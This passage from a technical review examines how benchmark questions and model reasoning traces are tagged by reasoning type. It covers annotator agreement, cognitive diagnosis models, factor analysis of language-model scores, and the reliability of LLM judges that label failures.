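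These numbers show weaker agreement than they seem to. If two raters differ by exactly one level on every question, s² is 0.5 and r_WG is still 0.83. GPT-4o could have been one level off on four out of five questions and still averaged 0.86. By the rule of thumb, one level is a tenfold difference in how many people could answer. The index also doesn't account for how often each level occurs, so it isn't comparable to the κ values for hand tagging. The paper confusingly calls the same range of figures a rank correlation in one place and r_WG in another.

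Even so, GPT-4o matched the agreed ratings about as well as the human raters had matched each other. The raters were authors who knew the rubrics well, but they still made mistakes. They attributed their disagreements to misread words, questions beyond their expertise, cultural differences and, probably, tiredness.

### What the ratings showed about tests and models

The researchers used the ratings to compare what 20 benchmarks are meant to measure with what their questions require. A Chinese civil service exam meant to test logical reasoning also requires a good deal of most other abilities. Three tests of reasoning about time had only a narrow range of demands, so they couldn't distinguish a good system from a very good one. Few questions in any of the benchmarks required social or spatial reasoning.

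To measure a model's ability on one scale, the researchers kept only the questions that demand no more on any other scale than on this one. They then fitted an S-shaped curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − d)))

where P is the chance of a right answer, d is the question's level, k sets how steep the curve is, and θ is the level at which the model succeeds half the time. That level is the model's ability. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had an ability of 4.3 for natural science, from about 3,800 questions, of which it answered 62% correctly. If the test had contained far more level 5 questions, the 62% would have dropped below 40%, but the ability would have stayed at 4.3. Ordinary scores by reasoning type don't have this property, so 70% on "logic" and 50% on "planning" may only mean that the planning questions were harder.

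Among the 15 models, knowledge depended mostly on model size. Models that write out long reasoning before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better on logic and quantities, as expected. They also did better at picking out relevant information and at working out what others think, though only about 300 questions tested the last skill.

The curve for one scale can still include failures caused by a lack of another ability, as happens with overlapping tags. The follow-up describes a question at level 4 for mathematics and level 3 for natural science, and a model with an ability of 6 in mathematics and 1 in natural science. The model will probably fail because it doesn't know the science. But mathematics is the question's highest demand, so the failure lowers the model's mathematics score and doesn't count toward its science score.

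The follow-up also reports newer results, for 21 models. On every scale, at least one model exceeded level 5, although no question in the collection is rated above 5. Estimates for the strongest models therefore depend on how reliably they answer questions that are too easy for them. None of the 21 was a Claude model, and the tests used text only, without tools.

### Longer lists of abilities

Some lists drawn from psychology are much broader. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) divides 14 domains into 91 subskills. The domains are in three layers, from perception, attention and memory up to abilities such as planning and moral reasoning. Several language models tagged 15,934 research papers with this scheme, but they did not tag questions, so the results describe what researchers study. Of the papers, 21.3% directly concern reasoning, and six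 of the domains appear in fewer than 2%.

Fang and colleagues also describe a 2026 framework by Burnell and colleagues, which separates basic mental faculties from composite ones that build on them. Fang and colleagues do not mention any tagging of questions with this framework.

Either list could serve as a tagging scheme, but the finer one would need a very large test. At roughly 350 questions per type, its 91 subskills would take about 32,000 questions if each question had one tag. The subskills may also draw fewer distinctions than their number suggests, because in 10 of the 14 domains a single subskill applied to at least 90% of the papers.

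### Predicting which answers will be right

If tags capture what makes a question hard for a system, they should help predict whether the system will answer correctly. The study that introduced the 18 scales tested this by training a simple statistical program, separately for each model, to predict success from a question's 19 numbers. The study compared this program with one that used averaged word vectors (numerical summaries of the words in the question) and with a small Llama model trained to make the prediction from the question's text.

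The table gives the chance that each method ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. Guessing would score 0.5. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What the prediction uses | New questions from familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Averaged word vectors | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
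| The question's text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 numbers did no better than the trained Llama model, though their estimates of the chance of success were more accurate, and fitting them took four seconds per model instead of 300 hours. They did better on tasks and benchmarks that the predictors had never seen. On new benchmarks, their advantage was larger than average for GPT-4o (0.83 against 0.74 for Llama) but almost zero for o1 (0.71 against 0.70). *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*, a press release from the research news service AlphaGalileo.

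This success isn't all due to reasoning types. The 19 numbers include how guessable, unusual and time-consuming a question is, and what knowledge it needs. The researchers found that six of the scales predict about as well as all 19.

Moayeri and colleagues also used their skill tags to send each question to whichever of the three models had done best on its skills, giving more weight to rarer skills. This raised overall accuracy by about 3%. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test of academic subjects, accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 59.5% for the best single model. But the skill scores came from all the other questions in the collection, including the rest of the same test, so they were based on many similar questions. GPT-4o alone did better on 5 of the 12 tests, including the three smallest.

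### When the type of reasoning didn't matter

*Beyond Confidence* comes closest to testing whether reasoning types themselves help to predict success. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence, ability, effort and four other qualities. The researchers checked which ratings best separated right answers from wrong ones. Three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, sorted the tasks in five ways, including by type of reasoning (deductive, causal, analogical, semantic, mathematical or none). Each task received the label that most of the three models chose, and their agreement was moderate, with an average κ of 0.57.

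The tags helped in one respect. A model's rating of its own effort was usually the best predictor of a wrong answer on tasks that need reasoning, while confidence and ability were better predictors on tasks that mainly need retrieval. Sorting the tasks by subject, such as coding or science, had shown no such clear pattern. Failures were also easier to predict on retrieval tasks than on reasoning tasks.

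But among the reasoning tasks, the type made no significant difference to how predictable the failures were, while difficulty did: failures were more predictable on easier tasks. So the tags were useful for telling retrieval from reasoning, but a finer division added nothing here. This is only modest evidence against finer types, because the models tagged whole tasks rather than individual questions, and 38 tasks leave few of each type. The study used the tags to choose between self-ratings and did not test how well a tag alone predicts a right answer.

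### How the procedure shapes the tags

The skills that a language model assigns to a question depend partly on the prompt. In a test on 1,195 questions, Moayeri and colleagues got an average of 9.98 skills per question when GPT-4o solved the question first, but only 6.32 when they just asked for a list. With the second prompt, GPT-4o answered about 4% of the questions instead of listing skills.

Limits on group size can also affect which type a question is assigned. *OmniMemBench* (2026) tests memory for long conversations that include pictures, sound and video. It sorts its questions into eight types, such as finding a single fact, combining several facts, and noticing that a fact has changed. Each type has a quota, and once it is full, any other question that fits that type best goes to its next-best type. This keeps the groups large enough to compare, but their sizes no longer reflect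 how common each type is.

The effect on scores could be large. A basic search program scored 0.98 on the single-fact questions and 0.57 on the multi-step ones. If 30% of the multi-step group were really single-fact questions that had overflowed, the program's score on the true multi-step questions would be only about 0.39, and the breakdown would make multi-step reasoning look easier than it is. Measuring the real overflow would require counting the questions that moved.

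The designers checked more strictly whether a question needs the picture or recording it refers to. They wrote the conversations so that nobody describes what a file shows. As an ablation test, they gave a text-only model the conversation without the files and removed the questions it could answer. This test and the other quality checks cut about 5,600 candidate questions to 2,719.

A system can also score well on one of the types by remembering very little. A program that kept only the most recent part of the conversation scored 0.96 on questions where the right response is to decline to answer, but 0.08 on questions about single facts.

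### Whether a model only describes its own method

In both of the large tagging studies, GPT-4o tagged the questions by the reasoning they required and was also one of the models tested on them. This may be circular, because a model may judge what a question needs from how it would answer it. Its tags may then be wrong on the questions it would answer badly, which are the ones a breakdown by reasoning type is supposed to explain.

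One example is Tang's question about returning a rental car to an agency across the street. A model that forgets the car has to get there would probably tag the question as a comparison of distances. The breakdown would then count its wrong answer as a comparison error and wouldn't show the actual failure, which is not imagining what happens on arrival.

Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on models being able to name the skills needed for questions they get wrong. The share of relevant tags was about the same whether or not GPT-4o had answered correctly, though they warn that this may not hold on harder tests. Their check would probably miss the rental-car mistake, because comparing distances is loosely relevant to that question and the error lies in the skill missing from the list. They accept that their lists may be incomplete.

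The human check on the 18 scales is better because the raters gave their own scores instead of approving GPT-4o's. If a model overlooked the simulation that the rental-car question requires, it would rate the question too low, and the human ratings could reveal the error. But the check covered 50 questions per scale, and an average over them can hide a few serious mistakes on trap questions.

The ratings predicted the results of another company's model, Llama 3.1 405B, on new benchmarks almost as well as GPT-4o's own (0.82 against 0.83), which is another reason to doubt that they describe only GPT-4o. On familiar tasks, GPT-4o was the most predictable of the 15 models, even for the two methods that didn't use its ratings, so its ratings may not explain this. One possible cause is that the researchers had dropped questions when two automatic graders disagreed about GPT-4o's answer, which would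 make its results cleaner than the others'.

Good predictions still don't prove that a question needs the ability rated high. GPT-4o could be good at rating how hard a question is but poor at identifying what makes it hard. A system may also answer without using the rated ability. The follow-up gives the example of a question about the distance between two obscure villages, which a person would have to calculate from angles and distances scattered over several documents. GPT-4o might reasonably rate it high on quantitative reasoning, and a human rater would agree, but a model that already knows the distance can answer without calculating. To find out whether a model calculated its answer, researchers would have to change the figures in the documents and see whether the answer changes with them.

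## Whether the types appear as separate abilities in the scores

If comparison and planning are separate abilities, some AI systems should do better on comparison questions and others on planning questions. If every system does equally well on both, the scores can't show that the two tags refer to different abilities.

Researchers use two statistical methods to look for separate abilities in the scores. Cognitive diagnosis, which comes from educational testing, starts from a list of skills and estimates which of them each system has. Factor analysis uses only the scores and estimates how many abilities are needed to explain them.

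### Working out which skill is missing

Cognitive diagnosis relies on a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each question and a column for each skill. An entry is 1 if the question requires the skill and 0 if it doesn't, so each row is the question's set of tags. *Curriculum Brain* (2026) traces the Q-matrix to work by Tatsuoka in 1983 and notes that experts have usually filled it in by hand.

A basic and widely used model is DINA, short for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate". The "and" means that a solver needs every required skill. The chance of a right answer is

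P(correct) = (1 − s)^η · g^(1 − η)

where η is 1 if the solver has all the skills that the question requires and 0 if any is missing. The slip, s, is the chance that a solver with all the skills still gets the question wrong. The guess, g, is the chance that a solver who lacks a skill gets it right anyway. The formula therefore gives 1 − s for the first kind of solver and g for the second.

Suppose a question requires retrieval and comparison, with s = 0.1 and g = 0.25. A system with both skills answers correctly 90% of the time, and a system that lacks one or both answers correctly 25% of the time. A wrong answer suggests that the system lacks at least one skill, but not which one. The table shows this for a system that, before it answers, is equally likely to have any of the four combinations of skills. The last column adds a right answer to a second question, which requires only retrieval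 and has the same s and g.

| Skills the system has | Chance of a right answer to the first question | Probability after a wrong answer | Probability after also getting the retrieval question right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 4% | 8% |
| Retrieval only | 25% | 32% | 59% |
| Comparison only | 25% | 32% | 16% |
| Neither | 25% | 32% | 16% |

Only the question that requires a single skill separates the last three rows. Adding more questions of the first kind wouldn't help. If every comparison question also requires retrieval, a system that can't retrieve will do equally badly on all of them whether or not it can compare. The earlier example, where arithmetic occurred only together with comparison, has the same problem. *Non-identifiability, equivalence classes, and attribute-specific classification in Q-matrix based Cognitive Diagnosis Models* (2013) treats this problem formally.

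Wrong tags can inflate the estimates of both guess and slip. Suppose the first question really requires only retrieval, but an annotator also tags it with comparison. Systems that can retrieve but not compare will get it right 90% of the time. If the four combinations of skills are equally common, the guess will seem to be 47% instead of 25%, and the model may credit some of these systems with a comparison skill they don't have. If the annotator instead leaves the comparison tag off a question that requires both skills, its slip will seem to be 43%, and systems that fail at comparing will look as if they can't retrieve.

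*Assessing the Performance of Diagnostic Classification Models in Small Sample Contexts* (2021) calls these errors overspecification and underspecification, and cites earlier studies in which such errors made the estimates of skills and questions less accurate. Annotators of the school science questions agreed on reasoning types only slightly more often than chance, so a Q-matrix made from their tags would probably contain many of these errors.

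### Skill profiles of language models

Some researchers still rely on experts to build the Q-matrix, as in *From Scores to Skills* (2025), which covers language models for finance, but this is hard to do for thousands of questions. Liu, Xu and Gu (2026), in *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, built most of their Q-matrix by computer. They used the answers that models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, gave to the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. After they dropped problems and models with less than 5% correct answers, 2,765 models and 903 problems remained.

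A program grouped the problems into 28 skills by the similarity of their text and solutions, and Gemini 3 Pro helped name the groups. Each problem started with one skill. The researchers then fitted DINA, letting it add or replace a problem's skills where the models' answers supported the change.

Some of the changes are sensible. One problem asks for the shortest distance from a point to a curve, and the fitting added "solve equations" to its original skill, "range of functions". Others are harder to accept, such as adding "game theory with integers" to a problem about adding up pairs of numbers from 1 to 6, although it involves no game. Liu and colleagues explain this as strategic reasoning, because a clever solver avoids adding every pair. A simpler explanation is that the models that solved this problem also tended to solve the others labeled with that skill. The fitting selects skills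 that help predict right answers, whether or not the problem requires what the skill's name describes.

The resulting profiles are uneven, as expected if the skills are separate. DeepSeek models had an average estimated mastery of 0.58 for common divisors and multiples but only 0.20 for vector operations. Qwen models were strong on nearly every skill, mostly between 0.55 and 0.75. But DINA fitted loosely, since models estimated to have every required skill still failed about half the time. Ranking the models by average mastery gave almost the same order as ranking them by plain accuracy (a correlation of 0.96). Liu and colleagues take this as support for their estimates. It supports the averages, but it can't show whether the differences between skills are real.

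*SkillEval* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the differences more directly, using 3,811 language models and 9,523 questions from five benchmarks: MATH, BIG-Bench Hard, and tests of graduate-level science, reasoning about stories and following instructions. GPT-4o mini listed the skills that each question requires, and a program merged the 13,276 different skill names into 100 skills. The paper's statistical model is more flexible than DINA. It gives each language model a mastery score between 0 and 1 for each skill, and it learns from the answers how skills combine.

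Three annotators with engineering degrees checked 780 of the tags and accepted 84% of them by majority vote. Their agreement was good (κ = 0.715), but they only accepted or rejected suggested skills and didn't look for skills that GPT-4o mini had missed.

Two questions show why the flexibility is useful. One, about people trading books, requires tracking the order of events and who has which book. The other asks for a text that meets a word limit and involves Urdu dialogue.

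| Skills the models have | Trading books | Word limit and Urdu |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 74% | 93% |
| Only the first (order of events, or word limits) | 33% | 97% |
| Only the second (tracking trades, or Urdu) | 22% | 42% |
| Neither | 10% | 12% |

The first question fits DINA's rule that a solver needs every skill, while the word-limit skill is enough for the second. Even the first result is not clear evidence of two abilities, because models with both skills are probably better at most things, which would also help them on the first question.

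Arda and colleagues checked for this across 41 skills with at least ten new questions each. They measured whether models with higher mastery of a skill did better on new questions tagged with it, after accounting for each model's general ability. As a comparison, they shuffled the tags among the questions within each benchmark.

| What they allowed for | Average correlation | With shuffled tags |
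|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.135 | −0.02 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 | not reported |

The skills therefore add something to an overall score and to benchmark scores, but almost nothing to a breakdown by subtask, such as the tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. This is fairly strong evidence against the fine-grained skills, since subtask scores need no tagging.

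A model's own profile also did little to help predict which individual questions it would get right. For 200 models left out of the fitting, predictions based on the average profile of the other models ranked a question the model got right above one it got wrong 68% of the time. Predictions based on a profile estimated from 7,618 of the model's own answers did so 69% of the time. Nearly all of the predictive power came from knowing which questions are hard for models in general.

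Some evidence does suggest separate abilities. If models differed only in one general ability, the best policy would be to send every question to the strongest model, which got 61.6% of new questions right. Choosing a model for each question by its skill profile raised this to 65.7%. By a calculation from the published results, more than half of the gain came from the mathematics questions, so it could mostly reflect some models being unusually good at mathematics.

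Arda and colleagues also point out that, on 723 of the 1,905 new questions, the strongest model was wrong and at least one much smaller model was right. That is nearly all of the roughly 732 questions the strongest model missed. With thousands of models answering, some will be right by luck, so this is weaker evidence of separate abilities than it sounds.

If the skills were general abilities, they should also carry over from one test to another. Arda and colleagues fitted their model to three benchmarks and tried to predict the answers on the other two, the story and instruction benchmarks. The predictions were no better than chance, although the first three included questions for 85 of the 100 skills. Poor estimates of how hard the new questions were may partly explain the failure, but the result gives little reason to think that a skill learned on one test means the same on another.

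### One general ability or several

Factor analysis avoids the tagging problem by using only test scores. Researchers tabulate many models' scores on many tests and calculate how closely the tests are correlated. If models that do well on one test also do well on the others, a single number for each model, called a factor, can reproduce most of the table. If mathematics scores rise and fall together but separately from reading scores, reproducing the table takes two factors. The variance explained is the share of the differences in scores that a factor accounts for. Some researchers use principal component analysis, a closely related method that gives similar figures.

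Psychologists developed the idea for people. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general intelligence behind all of them (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Among people, the first component typically explains 40% to 60% of the variance in test scores.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they named comprehension, language modeling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. These explained 33%, 31% and 17% of the variance, or 82% in total when summed before rounding. One of the researchers had tagged each task with its main ability beforehand, so the study also tests those tags.

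The tags only partly matched the factors. Tasks tagged as mathematical, inductive or "fluid" reasoning mostly depended on the reasoning factor, so the scores provided no evidence that these were separate abilities. But bAbI, which the researcher had tagged as deductive reasoning, depended about equally on all three factors. TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and was tagged as domain knowledge, depended more on the reasoning factor than any other task did.

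Burnell and colleagues warn that 29 models is a small sample and that the factors fitted the scores poorly. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two of the models, the largest versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored above 3 on it while no other model scored above 1.1. The factor may partly reflect whatever set those two apart, including their training to follow instructions.

Later studies mostly found one dominant factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found one across 156 models and ten benchmarks. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analyzed 4,395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Kearns also describes a 2024 study of the same leaderboard by Ilić and Gignac, who expected factors for abilities such as quantitative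 knowledge and reasoning but couldn't get a statistical model with those factors to fit. Two further studies, Krakauer's and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), used principal components.

| Study | Models | Tests or tasks | Variance explained by the largest factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, 31%, 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
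| *Observational Scaling Laws* | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Kearns, plain scores | 4,395 | 19 | 72%, 16% |
| Kearns, transformed scores | 4,395 | 19 | 41%, 37%, 14% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable, because some are shares of all the variance and others only of the variance that the tests have in common. The large samples also contain fewer independent models than their size suggests, because many models on the leaderboard are variants of one another. Ilić and Gignac cut their sample from 3,862 to 591 for this reason.

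Kearns's two rows use the same scores. A score can't fall much below the guessing rate or rise above 100%, so equal gains in ability produce smaller gains in score near the top. Kearns corrected for this by replacing each score p with a version of log[(p − c)/(1 − p)], where c is the guessing rate. On a four-option test, going from 90% to 95% then counts for more than going from 50% to 60%.

After this correction, the dominant factor split into three, so whether there is one factor or three depends on how researchers choose to measure scores before the analysis begins. The largest factor covers simple tasks such as counting objects and reading a small table. The second covers both logical deduction and detecting sarcasm, which few taxonomies would group together as one reasoning type. The third resembles a reasoning type, since its tasks require keeping track of changes, such as who holds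 which ball after a series of swaps.

Krakauer looked for changes over time on four tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models that write out long reasoning began to appear. The drop could mean that models are specializing, but the last group has only four models. These can differ along at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores were. Krakauer acknowledges that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor.

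The clearest specialization is in mathematics. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) finds that most academic subjects stay close to one general ability, while college and high-school mathematics and physics depart from it most. This fits the gains that Arda and colleagues got from choosing a different model for mathematics questions. But as with the legal skills that Moayeri and colleagues compared, the specialization may come more from training data than from a kind of reasoning.

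### Why a single factor doesn't make the types meaningless

A single reasoning ability, with the types as just names for its different uses, would produce one dominant factor, but separate abilities could also produce one in at least three ways.

Developers usually improve many things at once. Suppose three models of increasing size score 40%, 60% and 80% on comparison and 30%, 50% and 70% on planning. The scores correlate perfectly and one factor explains all the variation, yet the models could be using quite different processes for the two tasks, both of which improve with size. Krakauer similarly points out that early models are bad at everything and later ones are good at everything.

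Kearns goes further and argues that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for model size. Size is clearly part of the explanation but probably not all of it. It accounts for a little under half of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from the scores, the average correlation between tasks fell only from 0.64 to 0.48. The dominant factor also split into three when Kearns transformed the scores without using any information about size.

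Shared training data can have the same effect. Language models learn from much of the same internet text, and a model trained on more of it, or on a better selection, may improve at both comparing and planning because it has seen more examples of each.

The tests also overlap in what they require. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that mental tests could correlate without any general intelligence, because each draws on many small abilities and any two tests share some of them. The same applies to tests of reasoning types. If one test depends equally on retrieval and comparison and another equally on retrieval and planning, their scores will correlate at 0.5 even if the three abilities are uncorrelated. Since most questions require some retrieval, a general factor may partly reflect this shared requirement.

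Finding several factors wouldn't prove that the types are right either, because a factor can reflect a difference in task format as easily as a difference in ability. The four tasks that define Burnell's language modeling factor differ from the others in format as well as in what they measure, because they score models on predicting text instead of answering questions.

A better test would change one ability and see whether the others change with it. The nearest evidence comes from comparing models before and after instruction tuning, extra training that teaches a model to follow requests. Arda and colleagues compared 81 such pairs and found that only 14 of the 100 skills changed by a statistically significant amount. Eleven of these improved, mostly skills in following instructions. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models did better on the reasoning factor but worse on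 language modeling. Abilities can therefore change separately, but neither comparison shows one reasoning type changing without another.

Whether planning and comparison appear as separate abilities is still unknown. None of Burnell's 27 tasks or Kearns's 19 was designed to test planning, and factor analysis can't find an ability that none of the tests measure. The leaderboard that supplied the largest samples stopped taking new models in March 2025, so these results provide little evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

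## Labelling the reasoning a model writes down

Most of the evidence so far comes from labelling questions by the reasoning they require. Labels on traces concern what the system did, so they could show things that scores can't. For example, when a model recommends walking to the rental agency across the street, its trace may show that it compared the two distances and never mentioned the car.

Some researchers label each step of a reasoning trace by the kind of thinking it contains, while others label a failed trace by what went wrong. Both kinds of label are useful only if other labellers would choose the same ones and if the written reasoning influenced the answer.

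### Dividing a trace into steps

*Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) is a typical example of step labelling. Bloom's taxonomy ranks learning goals used in teaching, from remembering facts up to creating something new. The paper prompts a language model to start a new segment whenever the solver finishes one kind of operation, and to give each segment exactly one level. A segment that combines several levels gets the highest, which raises the share of the harder types, as a similar rule did for Trischler and colleagues. The labeller must also work only from the words in the trace, without assuming anything they imply. This makes the labels easy to check, but any step the solver didn't write down gets no label.

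Counting the labelled steps can also mislead, because models can write many steps that are redundant or irrelevant. In *Reasoning Denoiser* (2026), annotators sorted 4,355 steps that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving problems from the AIME mathematics competition. They found that 27.1% were informative, 48.8% made a point that a later step expressed more fully, and 24.1% were irrelevant.

The labels can be fairly reliable. *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding* (2026) reports agreement of κ = 0.816 between people and a language model that labelled steps in programming traces with types such as designing a solution and planning its implementation. Annotators of the school science questions reached only about 0.21, probably because they had no written steps to look at. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, seven people checked 84 of the passages that GPT-5 had sorted into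 eight reasoning operations. The check supported using the labels for averages but showed noticeable uncertainty about the labels.

A model can also label its own reasoning steps as it writes them. In *mSCoRe*, Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen (2025) gave eight models a list of ten reasoning skills, such as deductive, analogical, temporal and moral reasoning. The models answered multiple-choice questions about everyday and social knowledge, naming one skill for each step. A language model had written a reference line of reasoning for each question. The references used more varied skills as the questions got harder, while o1 kept relying on deduction. Ngo and colleagues think this rigidity probably explains why o1's scores fell.

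That is only one possible explanation. The reference reasoning grew more varied partly because the researchers told the model writing it to add a step at each level. o1 also answered 67% of the hardest English questions about everyday knowledge correctly, so many of them evidently didn't need the skills missing from its traces.

Asking for the labels also changed the results. On the social questions at the fourth of seven difficulty levels, o1 scored 65.3% when it had to name a skill for each step and 40.3% when it reasoned step by step without naming any. The reasoning a model writes while labelling its steps may therefore be poor evidence of how it reasons without labels.

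### What successful runs show

In *SAGE*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) used trace labels to compare questions their system wrote with those in MuSiQue, an existing multi-step test. The system writes questions meant to take several Wikipedia searches to answer. One language model drafts a question and answer, a search agent tries to answer the question, and the first model revises it if the agent finds a different answer or needs too few searches.

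They took 100 runs from each set in which the agent answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the Google model that had also written the new questions and answered both sets, then proposed a list of strategies and marked which appeared at each step. Calculation appeared in 35% of the new questions and 5% of the MuSiQue questions, and temporal reasoning in 32% and 8%.

The difference is too large to be luck. With 100 runs each, the 95% intervals for calculation are about 26% to 45% for the new questions and 2% to 11% for MuSiQue. The new questions took more searches on average (4.9 against 2.7), and longer runs give any strategy more chances to appear, but that can hardly explain a sevenfold difference. The labels are loosely defined, however. The prompt's example of temporal reasoning is working out the time between two dates, which is also a calculation. Its definition of self-correction mentions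 "a list of stations", apparently left over from one run.

Xu and colleagues present the percentages as the reasoning types "required to answer questions", but the runs can't support that claim because a successful run shows only one way of reaching the answer. For example, an agent may calculate a person's age from two dates when another article states it, so the run includes an unnecessary calculation. Two of the strategies, self-correction and hypothesis generation, depend heavily on the agent. It corrects itself when a search has failed, which may be due more to the search program than to the question. Choosing only successful runs also leaves out any reasoning the agent couldn't manage.

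Their own analysis shows how far the intended steps can differ from the necessary ones. Only 18% of the first-draft questions were correct and needed as many searches as planned. After three rounds of revision, the figure was 50%. When a question was too easy, the most common reason (35%) was that one document contained several of the facts. In another 21% of cases, a single search found facts from different documents.

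Xu and colleagues measured a question's difficulty by letting the agent try it four times and taking the smallest number of searches in any correct run. They could have labelled strategies in a similar way, counting calculation, for example, as required only if every correct run used it. The labels would still depend on one agent, but they would come closer to showing the least reasoning needed to answer the question.

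### A failure category that depended on the order of checks

Labels on failures seem even more useful, because they could help a developer decide what to fix. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) tried to measure one kind of failure across twelve models and eleven languages, but its results showed that the measurement meant little.

The models solved 22 school mathematics problems, built from eight basic structures with varying numbers. After Beesetty removed records in which the procedure had broken down, 2,316 answers remained, of which 1,546 were wrong. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 5, read each answer alongside the question and the correct result. It decided whether the answer was right and quoted any evidence it found for three kinds of failure:

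- Compositional collapse: the model notices a necessary part of the problem and later drops or misuses it.
- Reasoning drift: the early steps are right, but a later mistake spreads through the rest.
- Format instability: the answer breaks a required layout (this applied to only two of the problems).

A program then checked each wrong answer for the three in that order and assigned the first that matched. It labelled the rest as misunderstanding the problem. Collapse was the most common label for all twelve models.

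Half of the wrong answers (50.1%) had evidence for more than one kind of failure, nearly always collapse and drift together. A single mistake can show both. Suppose a parking fee doubles after three hours, and a model notes this, correctly works out the fee for the first three hours, and then uses the original rate for the rest. The model dropped something it had noticed, and its early steps were right until a later one went wrong.

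When Beesetty checked for drift first and changed nothing else, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders of checking, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%, and the share labelled as drift ranged from 14.9% to 64.7%. The rule that ranks certain tags last for school science questions has a similar effect.

The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for more than one kind, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Beesetty could not tell whether Sonnet 5's mistakes were easier to classify or whether the judge treated its own writing differently.

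### Agreement on the answer but not on the failure

Beesetty then asked native speakers, one for each of the eleven languages, to read 179 of the traces. They judged whether the answer was right and, if it wasn't, whether the model had noticed a key detail and then dropped or misused it (collapse). They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether the answer was right (κ = 0.932). On the 142 traces they had marked wrong, they agreed with the judge about collapse 50.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 45.7% (κ = 0.093).

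This could mean that collapse is too vague for anyone to recognize consistently, or that the judge was applying it in its own way. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 traces. This second group marked 21 as unclear, and the table covers the rest. It also includes a test in which the same judge model received the instructions Beesetty had given to people.

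| Labels for collapse compared | Traces | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second native speakers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| First native speakers and judge | 121 | 50.4% | 0.074 |
| Second native speakers and judge | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
| First native speakers and judge with human instructions | 106 | 77.4% | 0.537 |
| Second native speakers and judge with human instructions | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |
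| Judge with its original and with human instructions | 106 | 58.5% | 0.197 |

The last three rows cover fewer traces because the judge also marked some as unclear once it had that option. On those 106 traces, its original labels agreed with the second native speakers' labels at only 0.147. So the instructions caused most of the disagreement, and the same model's labels under different instructions hardly agreed with each other.

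The original instructions differed from those given to the human labellers in four ways. They counted details the model had "invented" as well as those it had noticed, asked for evidence of every kind of failure, gave no example, and told the judge to grade against the official answer. Beesetty can't say which of these differences mattered most. A second judge model wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro, given the original instructions, agreed more with the first judge (κ = 0.348) than with the human labellers.

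The agreement between people is good evidence that the category can work, with some reservations. Both groups saw the same example, in which someone calculates a quantity and then leaves it out. This may have led them to read the category in the same narrow way. If all 21 unclear traces count as collapse, κ between the groups falls to 0.467. The study also tested only one category, on school mathematics.

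### A translation error that looked like a reasoning failure

The judge labelled 66.2% of the 142 traces as showing collapse, while the first native speakers labelled 36.6% that way. Beesetty traced much of this gap to two problems about the share of puppies that have spots. In the English version, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", but the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots.

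The official answer, 89%, counts Ibrahim's 702 puppies as spotted. The text omits that detail and supports 11%. All twelve models got these problems wrong in both languages, though most had reasoned correctly from the text. The judge, which compared their work with the official answer, recorded collapse in 27 of 32 traces, while the two groups of native speakers recorded it in 4 and 8. One reviewer noted, without being asked, that a model had treated the puppies as unspotted because the text never mentioned spots.

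Without the round that contained these two problems, the judge's rate was 56.5% and the native speakers' 48.2%, so most of the apparent bias disappeared. Agreement on individual traces stayed low (κ = 0.180), so the judge and the speakers could report similar totals while choosing different traces. In another problem, the original had eight vacant apartments in each of five buildings, but the Chinese translation said that every apartment in some buildings was vacant, which changed the answer from 40 to 500. Comparing the numbers in different translations can catch that mistake but not the missing spots, because the translation of the puppy problem kept all its numbers.

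### Agreement in other studies of failures

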